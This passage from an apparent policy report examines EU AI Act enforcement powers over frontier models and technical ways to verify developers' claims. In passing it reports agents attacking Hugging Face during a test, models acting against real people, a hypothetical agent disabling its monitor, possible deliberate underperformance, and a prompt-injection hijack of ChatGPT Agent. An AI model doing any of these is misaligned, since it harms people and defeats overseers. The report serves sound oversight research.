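The other set went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. They had to provide the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. Mondaq reports that this set alone went to more than 30 companies. But TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as giving more than 30 as the total for both subjects, and he is the better source. So it is unclear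 how many companies had to answer the security questions. The Commission did not publish the names, though cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their models' attacks.

The companies had to reply, although the letters' title suggests otherwise. Mätzler says the Office called them a "Simple request for information", and Regnier used similar words. According to Mondaq, the AI Act lets companies ignore a "simple" request only when it concerns an AI system, such as a chatbot, that the AI Office supervises itself. Under Article 91, which covers models, the provider "shall supply the information requested". Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen had also said requests would become mandatory in August. Regnier probably meant only that the Commission wasn't accusing anyone.

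The questions about outside evaluation could be especially useful. Anthropic and OpenAI can both remove some confidential information from evaluators' public reports. The AI Office could use Article 91 to ask for the full reports and the evaluation contracts, then judge whether the removed passages change the conclusions.

The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab48 also notes that models released before August 2025 have a transition period until August 2027. A company may therefore have little documentation to hand over for an older model.

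### Testing a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model for two reasons, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office can check whether a company complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 wasn't enough. It can also investigate a systemic risk at European level, without having to send questions first.

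The Commission's request must explain its purpose and reasons and set a deadline. The implementing regulation allows access to the model, including its weights, its source code and the computers that host it. Officials can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. They can also set a minimum speed for this access, so a company can't comply by offering a connection too slow to run the tests.

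A draft of these rules went to consultation in spring 2026. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that testers need access to a model's weights because some risks don't show up when testers can only send it questions. It cited METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR had warned that its tests might not work if the model deliberately underperformed, and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, said the draft needed significant improvements. The final rules allow access to weights.

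On paper, this is deeper access to the model than METR has at Anthropic, where it can't see the architecture. But METR can talk to Anthropic's staff every day, and Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interviews. Mondaq describes a separate power to interview people and inspect premises. That power applies to AI systems that the Office supervises, including products that a company builds on its own model. Officials could therefore probably question staff about ChatGPT, but it is less clear that they could question them about a model without a product.

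The Commission can also order the company to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This prevents the company from copying the test questions and training its model to pass them, but if the two sides later disagree about a result, only the testers will have a record of it. Official tests can also go wrong. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 evaluations, models acted against real people and organisations. The Commission should therefore keep its own complete logs whenever it orders a company to stop logging.

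The Commission can have outside experts do the testing, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. A company can object in writing that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the company's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves it. This standard makes it hard for companies to delay a test by challenging the expert. The independence rule could be a bigger problem because METR and Apollo Research both have agreements with frontier developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experts with recent experience inside these companies and experts with no ties to them.

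### Ordering changes or a withdrawal

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission tell a company to meet its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The text sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, which is more drastic but only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court might still expect strong evidence before allowing a withdrawal.

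A company can argue its case in a structured dialogue, if the Office holds one, and can offer commitments. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter. Suppose tests show that an agent can switch off its monitor. The company might offer to run the monitor on a separate machine and let officials repeat the test. This would be faster than a court case, but the Office would need enough expertise to judge whether the change actually fixes the problem. A company that refuses to act risks a fine, though the Commission must first give it at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings.

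The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

Withdrawing a product from the market can do little about the kind of incident that prompted the August requests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and most of them ran on an unreleased model. Taking OpenAI's products off the European market would not have stopped that test. A recall also can't retrieve a model that people have already downloaded.

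### Alerts from the scientific panel

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The company has no formal role at this stage, so it can usually object only once the Office asks it for something.

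The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's procedure. With 60 members, the panel needs 31 votes to issue an alert. The Office can ask for more information, and once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. This pace is reasonable for a risk that builds up over months, but it would be far too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about four and a half days.

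With the support of only 20 members, the panel can also ask the Commission to send a company an Article 91 request. A member working on one of the panel's tasks must show that the task cannot be done without the information. The lower threshold makes sense because experts often need documents to tell whether an alert is justified.

Two other rules may weaken the panel. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently do it unpaid. At least four-fifths of the members must also come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. That leaves at most 12 places for people from elsewhere, including the United States and the UK, where many of the people who know frontier models best live.

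### Voluntary testing in the UK and the US

By May 2026, before its new powers took effect, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but still had no access to it. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being pressed. The UK institute had no legal power over Anthropic either, so it probably got early access largely because of its technical staff and working relationship with the company.

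Voluntary tests have led to fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and use a computer. An attacker could combine the flaws with hidden instructions to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI's engineers had initially thought that other protections made the flaws harmless, but the attack worked about half the time. The company fixed the flaws within one business day.

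The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in the same period. OpenAI gave it access to unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with fewer restrictions, and the reasoning of the system that checks for dangerous answers. This access let the testers find out why an attack worked, which an ordinary customer could only guess. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI changed some of its safeguards in response.

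| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for testing | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company | AI Act, Article 92 |
| Access | Varies; has included prototypes and models without safety filters | Varies by agreement | Up to employee level, including weights |
| Timing | Before or after release, if the company agrees | Up to 30 days before release under the August 2026 arrangement | By the Commission's deadline |
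| Results | Reports that changed OpenAI's safeguards in 2025; findings on unauthorised actions and weaker monitoring in 2026 | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within a day | Replies to its first requests still under review in October 2026 |
| If a company refuses | No test | No test | Possible fine |

The results in the table show the voluntary system at its best, because the companies had agreed to take part and wanted the flaws fixed. When a company doesn't invite the testers, the public may learn nothing. Anthropic, for example, didn't invite the UK institute to test Mythos 5.1 before release. Refusal matters less for models that anyone can download. In 2025 the US center used its own computers to evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, without needing DeepSeek's help.

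The US government also has blunter powers than testing. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to a company statement in The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The center belongs to the same department, so an American company can't assume it can refuse a test without consequences. But officials don't learn what a model can do by suspending it, and companies may be less frank with testers whose department can shut their products down. The UK institute can't punish anyone, which may be one reason companies show it unfinished work.

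Informal contact has been useful to the EU as well. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. They did so voluntarily, but it was days before the Commission gained the power to fine them, so it is hard to tell whether they acted out of goodwill or caution.

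### Enough people to use the powers

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* (tportal) gives 37, and Agence Europe reported earlier that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on safety. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) says the Office is adding 38 people. The unit would roughly double if they all joined it, but AP describes a wider job that also includes deepfakes.

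Apollo Research is using six people for four months to test a few claims at OpenAI. If a European evaluation took the same effort, 36 people could complete at most 18 a year, with nobody left to read companies' replies, handle incident reports or write legal decisions. Four or five a year might be more realistic. That could cover the leading developers once a year, but they release important models more often than that.

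The experts behind the Code of Practice's safety chapter wanted a unit of 100 people, and a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's hiring difficulties to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to hire from every member state. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, is an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety.

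The Office has started to fill some of these gaps. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, and the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These should let officials run tests without relying entirely on a company's computers. They will also have to be better sealed than those the companies used.

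The Office has so few staff that it must decide whom to examine first. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, who wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. This seems right for testing. The Office could send written questions to 30 companies with little effort, but officials would probably learn more from a careful evaluation of one leading model than from a hurried look at ten.

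### Officials stationed inside AI companies

Hungary has proposed placing EU teams within AI companies. Like an embedded evaluator, an official who was there every day could notice problems without guessing what to request. Current EU law doesn't clearly provide for this, because access under Article 92 is granted for a particular evaluation and a stated purpose. A company could perhaps offer to host officials as a commitment under Article 93, but a permanent scheme would probably need a new law.

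Nuclear power offers a working model of on-site inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at commercial power plants since the late 1970s. The plant must give them office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees, and it can't replace an inspector it dislikes. Large American banks have similar arrangements with their examiners.

Being on site doesn't guarantee that inspectors will recognise a problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The damage had built up over years while inspectors were based at the plant. An AI company would be harder to watch because its training runs may be spread over several data centres, and most of the warning signs are in logs that nobody can read in full.

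Inspectors can also grow too close to the people they inspect. A review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 financial crisis found that its examiners often deferred to the banks. One person interviewed said they had seen this begin within three weeks of starting the job. An inspector at an AI company would face the same social pressure, and might also hope for a job there that paid several times a government salary.

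The usual remedy is to move inspectors regularly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally limits a posting to seven years. For AI, two years might be better, since knowledge of a company's older systems quickly becomes less useful. But a new inspector may need months to learn how the company works, so frequent moves would leave a small agency with many inexperienced inspectors. Short, unannounced visits by a second team would be a useful check, because its members would have no friendships with the company's staff.

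Geography is an even bigger obstacle for the EU, because most leading developers do their research in the United States, where European officials have no authority to enter an office. An American company could invite them in, but the US government might object. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a "very big price". An EU team could more easily work from a company's European office with remote access to its systems, but it would miss the lunchtime conversations that make residency valuable.

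### Government or private testers

The best argument for government testers is that they don't need the company's business or goodwill. They can give several competitors the same test and compare the results, and the law can protect their access even after a harsh report. They may also be able to use classified information. A private biologist can test whether a model explains a dangerous experiment, but scientists at a government laboratory may know which missing detail would make the experiment work.

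Governments have conflicts of interest too. A ministry may want its country's AI companies to beat foreign competitors, or may use their models in its armed forces. An intelligence agency that learns of a new way to hack computers may prefer to keep it secret for its own use. Elections can change what government testers are allowed to study or publish. Private evaluators can be freer to criticise a government, and they can usually hire specialists faster and pay them more.

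It seems best for the state to guarantee access and for outside specialists to do much of the testing. Article 92 already allows this, but the Commission would need enough skilled staff to choose the experts and question their results. It should also publish as much of the results as it safely can, so that people outside the company and the government can check whether the tests were sound.

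## Technical methods for checking a company's claims

Even officials with a legal right to a model's weights have to trust that the company handed over the correct ones. Statistics, cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of that trust with evidence. They can help a company prove that the model it tested is the model it runs, that a test took place and gave the reported result, and that the company has declared all its large training runs and internal uses. Proving that a declaration is complete is by far the hardest.

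### Is the tested model the one in use?

The simplest check is to compare hashes of the model's weights. A hash function is a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. An evaluator can record the hash of the model it tested, and an inspector can later compare it with the hash of the file on the company's servers. This takes very little computation and reveals nothing useful about the weights.

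A matching hash shows that the right file is on the server, but not that the server uses it to answer users. Hash checks can also be too strict. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely (quantization), which changes the hash completely even if the model's behaviour barely changes.

An outsider can instead compare answers. Models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model will answer the same prompt differently, and the outsider has to compare many answers at once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

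MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference model, y and y′ are two answers from the service under test, k scores how similar two answers are, and E means the average over many pairs. E[k(x, x′)] measures how similar the reference model's answers are to each other, E[k(y, y′)] does the same for the service's answers, and E[k(x, y)] measures how similar the service's answers are to the reference model's. If the service runs the reference model, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

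Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The reference model answers "Canberra" 90 percent of the time and "Sydney" 10 percent, while the service answers "Canberra" 60 percent of the time and "Sydney" 40 percent. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two answers from the service with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token.

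With a limited number of answers, the statistic is rarely exactly zero, even when the models are identical. To allow for this, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, compute the statistic again, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 1 percent of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically caught a compressed or watermarked model 77 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven of the services differed from the weights Meta had published, when a 1 percent false-alarm rate would lead one to expect less than one. Some were further from the original than an entirely different model would have been. Each test cost less than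 a dollar. (Liang co-founded one of the nine companies tested, Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this.)

A difference doesn't prove cheating, since a software bug can cause one too. The bigger problem is that a company may try to evade the test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test did no better than chance when a compressed model supplied only a fifth of the answers. They also point out that a provider could recognise likely test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

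Newer methods try to detect this kind of mixing. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be odd for the claimed model, because honest differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of requests sent to a substitute model. *KBF* (2026), which uses the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint, caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. These results are encouraging, but a method with a 17 percent false-alarm rate would still raise no false alarms in 16 comparisons about one time in 20.

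All of these methods need genuine answers to compare against. For a closed model, an evaluator could save the answers it collects before release and compare them with the public product's answers every week. The evaluator can't do this for a model that only employees use, unless the company lets it send prompts to the internal version.

A verifier that holds the weights can run a much stricter check. A model's random choices come from a number called a seed, and if the company discloses the seed, the verifier can rerun the model and compare the answers token by token. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The rest can differ because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. In one experiment they cite, a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt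 in 1,000 runs, even with random choice switched off. Karvonen and colleagues could still detect heavy compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens. The EU's AI Office could use this method because it can demand access to weights, but customers of a closed model can't use it.

### Proving that a test ran and what it found

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the audit example, reports that its model completed 12 percent of an auditor's hacking tasks. The auditor wants to keep its tasks secret, and Larkfield wants to keep its weights secret. Both can use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that works roughly like this:

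1. The hardware loads a program that both sides have inspected, and signs a measurement of it. Each side checks the signature before sending anything.
2. Larkfield sends its model and the auditor sends its tasks and scoring code, all encrypted.
3. The program decrypts everything inside the sealed environment and hashes the model, the tasks and the code.
4. It runs the test and computes the score.
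5. The hardware signs a statement that ties the hashes to the score, and the program publishes it in a public log.

Anyone can then check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes two more checks for graphics chips (GPUs), the processors that run most AI models. The verifier compares the measurements with expected values. It also supplies a new random number for the chip to include in its report, which stops a company from reusing an old report.

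Larkfield can later load its model into another sealed environment to serve customers. If the hash matches the one in the log, customers know they are using the model the auditor tested. Officials could also use such a system for tests under the EU's AI Act. The company couldn't copy the test questions, so the Commission would have less reason to order it to stop logging.

The prototype was slow, and it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as an ordinary GPU, to run a compressed model with only 8 billion parameters. Most of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors, while the sealed environment roughly doubled the price. Sealed GPUs do much better. Cai and colleagues measured a speed loss of less than 3 percent on an Nvidia H100 handling 64 requests at once.

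The largest models need many GPUs working together, and in April *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed the lack of support for such multi-GPU setups as the main limitation. That may already be out of date for running models, because *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), from August, describes a newer generation that also encrypts the links between GPUs. Supporting training across thousands of chips is a much larger step. There is also no common standard for checking attestations from different manufacturers, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), so an auditor has to learn each system separately.

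With hardware attestation, a regulator has to trust the chip maker, because anyone who obtained its signing keys could forge a result. The regulator also has to consider who has physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers have increasingly given up resistance to physical attacks in return for speed. That is tolerable for a hospital that rents servers from a cloud company with no interest in its data, but much less so for a regulator checking a company that keeps the hardware in its own building, because that company has both the motive and the time to tamper with it. Running important tests at a neutral site would be safer.

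Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers. This would make results harder to forge, because a forger would have to break the security of every manufacturer's hardware. But it would also make the weights and the test questions easier to steal, because breaking any one manufacturer's hardware would be enough.

### Proofs that rely on mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a company could prove that a model with a particular fingerprint gave a particular answer to a prompt. The company turns the model's arithmetic into a huge set of equations and combines them using random numbers that it can't choose. If any step of the calculation was wrong, the combined equations almost certainly won't balance. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South,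 Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to test scores, so that a company can prove what its model scored on public questions while keeping the weights private.

Such proofs used to take far too long for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and a model makes a pass for every token it writes. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters.

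In November 2026 Anthropic and its partners released FlashProve, which can prove 1,000 tokens from the same model in about nine seconds on one H100. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof is about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing proofs still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

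Proving a company's answers is already practical for some tests. Proofs for 10,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each would take about 25 hours on one H100. A regulator could also have the company commit to all its answers and then demand proofs for a random 300, which would take about 45 minutes. If the company had faked 1 percent of the answers, the regulator would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. Proofs are not yet practical for tests of agents, because FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and an agent can easily produce millions.

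FlashProve also proves replies from a slightly different model than the one companies normally run. It replaces the usual rounded arithmetic with whole numbers, so that every calculation has one correct result. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version, and none matched that version's preferred token at every position. A company would have to serve the whole-number version to prove its replies exactly, and Anthropic has announced no plans to do this with Claude.

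Two independent projects make other compromises. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves replies from models with about 32 billion parameters. It handles up to 16,384 tokens and takes 41 to 50 times the normal computing time. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the ordinary arithmetic and proves only random samples of it, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and more computation, and Song has produced complete proofs only for small models.

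The main advantage over secure hardware is that nobody has to trust a chip maker or the owner of the building, though people do have to trust the software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but that result doesn't cover the fast program most people would use to check FlashProve's proofs. The fast program agreed with a slower, formally verified one on every test proof.

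### Logs that nobody can rewrite

Hardware and mathematical checks don't stop a company from running a test 20 times and publishing only the best result. To prevent this, a regulator needs a complete list of the runs and some assurance that nobody has edited it.

A hash chain lets a regulator detect whether a company has altered its old logs. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the company sends the newest hash to the regulator every hour. If someone later changes or deletes an old entry, the hashes from that point on change and no longer match the ones the regulator holds. The regulator receives only a few dozen characters an hour, which reveal no trade secrets, and the method costs almost nothing.

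A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the computer wrote it, or that the computer recorded everything. If an agent falsified its log entries before they reached the chain, the chain would still be valid. For tests, the sealed environment could number each run and write the entry itself, so an auditor who saw run 20 would know to ask about the other 19. The company could still practise outside that environment if it had the test questions.

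### Looking for undeclared training runs

No test of a model can show that a company has no other models. Regulators can instead start with the chips, since a large training run needs many thousands of them for weeks or months. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate how much computing each customer uses:

Compute = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

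If a company runs 40,000 chips for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, and each chip's peak is 10^15 operations a second, the chips perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. This is just over the threshold in California's SB 53. The figures for this calculation come from allocation logs, bills and usage records, which cloud companies already keep.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains how to use such totals to look for a hidden run. The company shows that most of its chip time went to permitted work and argues that the remainder is too small for a violation. Over a year, 100,000 of the same chips at the same utilization could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations, the company would have to account for more than 92 percent of this total. Companies with more chips, which most need watching, have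 to keep more precise accounts. With a million chips, a company would have to account for more than 99 percent.

Regulators can gather some evidence without relying on the company's description of its work. For example, a group of chips with only slow connections to the rest can't take part in a large training run, whatever work it is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. The company would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Such a record might also have exposed the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because a sealed test shouldn't have produced any outside traffic.

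Measuring the electric current a GPU draws can also help check whether it is running the work a company declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used this method to catch all 188 attempts to hide training among declared work, usually within about three seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 monitored GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the method would need far fewer errors or some way of combining the signals. It also depends on an honest recording of normal work. When the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of a problem.

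None of this helps if the company uses a data centre that the regulator doesn't know about, or splits a run among several cloud companies under different names. Cloud companies could detect split runs by comparing records. They are a useful source because they bill for the computing, but they are not entirely independent of AI companies. For example, Microsoft is working with OpenAI on secure computing, and Amazon is doing the same with Anthropic.

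### Checking the history of a training run

When a company declares a training run, its records can show whether it described the run accurately. Under the scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the company saves its code, the order of its training data and regular snapshots of the model's weights. A verifier starts from one snapshot, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the saved version. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that checking every snapshot would mean repeating the whole run, so the verifier has to choose a few.

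Suppose there are 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 30 at random. The chance of catching at least one faked segment is about 96 percent if the company faked 100 of them, but only 3 percent if it faked one. Repeating 30 segments of the 90-day run above would occupy all 40,000 chips for nearly three days. No regulator has a cluster that size, so the regulator would probably have to use the company's.

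*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds two checks. The company commits to a random seed before training, which makes it harder to invent a false training history afterwards. The verifier can also test whether a snapshot of the model does unusually well on the data the company says it has just trained on, because models temporarily overfit to recent examples. Choi and colleagues caught a wide variety of attacks with these checks.

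Zero-knowledge proofs are far from covering a whole training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took about 131 seconds to generate a proof for a 512-token check on a 13-billion-parameter model, while developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording the computation used to produce it. Adding up the receipts would give the total computation used for a finished model, but the method requires new hardware.

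Accurate records of one run don't rule out another, undisclosed run. But each run that a verifier confirms accounts for some of the company's chip time, leaving less in which to hide something else.

### Finding undeclared internal use

A company's internal use of AI is harder to detect than training. An agent that rewrites the company's own code needs the same kind of computation as one that works for a customer, so current sensors and traffic totals may not be enough to tell the two apart.

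Billing records might help officials estimate how much a company uses its own models. If the company's chips generate 10 billion tokens a day and paying customers account for 8 billion, the other 2 billion went to free users, tests or staff. Officials could ask the company to break down the remainder, then check a sample against its logs. This would show roughly how much the company used its models internally, but even a small amount of use can be dangerous. To find out what the models were used for, officials would need to read the agents' records and question the staff who set the tasks.

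| Method | What a regulator must trust | Cost at frontier scale | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | That the server really uses the file | Negligible | Available |
| Comparing answers | Genuine reference answers; that the company can't spot the test | Low | Available for released models; weaker if only some answers come from a substitute |
| Rerunning with a shared seed | The verifier's copy of the weights | Low, for a sample of answers | Software exists; needs access to weights |
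| Secure hardware | The chip maker and whoever holds the machine | A few percent on one GPU; unclear for very large models | Close to practical for tests; no common standard |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the checking software | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time | Prototype; short texts only |
| Hash-chained logs | That the computer recorded events truthfully and completely | Negligible | Available |
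| Compute accounting | The operator's records and a complete list of data centres | Mostly staff time, plus any sensors | Possible from existing records; sensors experimental |
| Rerunning parts of training | That the company saved genuine records | About 3 percent of the run, in the example above | Research |

### A valid proof of a bad test

The hardware would sign Larkfield's 12 percent even if the auditor's hacking tasks were too easy or its scoring program marked correct answers as failures. The signature confirms only that a particular model received that score on a particular test, not that the test measures anything worth knowing or that the model behaves the same way outside it.

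The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues shows how an attested score can mislead. Their hardware had too little memory for the full model, so they compressed it and provided a way to prove which original the compressed copy came from. The compressed copy scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, while the full-precision model scored 58.9 percent on an ordinary GPU. They attribute the gap to the compression and to differences in how much text each set-up could handle. Even if every signature were valid, a regulator that treated the attested score as the original's would underestimate it by 7.5 points. In a test of dangerous abilities, such an error would make the model seem less dangerous than it is.

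A regulator can at least prevent a company from choosing an easier test by approving a test in advance and accepting only results that include the hash of that test. Someone competent still has to read the questions and the scoring code before the test is approved. If the test is secret, other researchers see only the hash and can't look for mistakes, so auditors should publish their questions once they stop using them.

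## What safety tests can and cannot show

Even if Larkfield tests the right model, reports every run and scores the answers correctly, the result can mislead a regulator. The regulator wants to know how the model will behave in millions of future uses, but the test covers perhaps a thousand.

### How much a clean record rules out

The earlier sandbox example, in which 500 clean runs left room for an escape rate of about 0.6 percent, follows a general rule. For n independent runs that each carry a chance p of failure, statisticians commonly set the upper limit at the failure rate that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

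(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. That rate might be acceptable for rude replies but not for break-ins. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs. A single failure in 1,000 runs raises the limit from 0.3 to about 0.47 percent.

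Testers often have fewer independent runs than they report. They might write 20 scenarios and run each one 50 times. If the model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, testers learn little more from the 1,000 runs than they would from 20, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14 percent. Companies should therefore report the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs.

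The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Suppose the agent comes across an expired password in 1 percent of real sessions and breaks a rule in a tenth of those, but no tester thought of expired passwords. The agent will break the rule about 1,000 times in a million sessions, and even ten million clean runs of the existing test would not reveal it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that passing behavioural tests cannot by itself establish that a model is aligned, because all such tests rely on a finite set of interactions under a particular protocol.

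### Tests that understate what a model can do

A model may fail a task because the testers gave it a poor prompt, too few tools or too little time. Researchers call this under-elicitation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference time makes. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than testers usually allow. The models could also submit many answers to the same task and summarise their earlier work when they reached the limit on how much text they could process at once.

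| Test | Usual maximum budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

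The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 of its tasks and the gain varied a lot between models. The hacking results are the most relevant to a regulator. The institute gave ten models 71 hacking challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving when they reached that limit, so the test didn't find the most that any of them could do.

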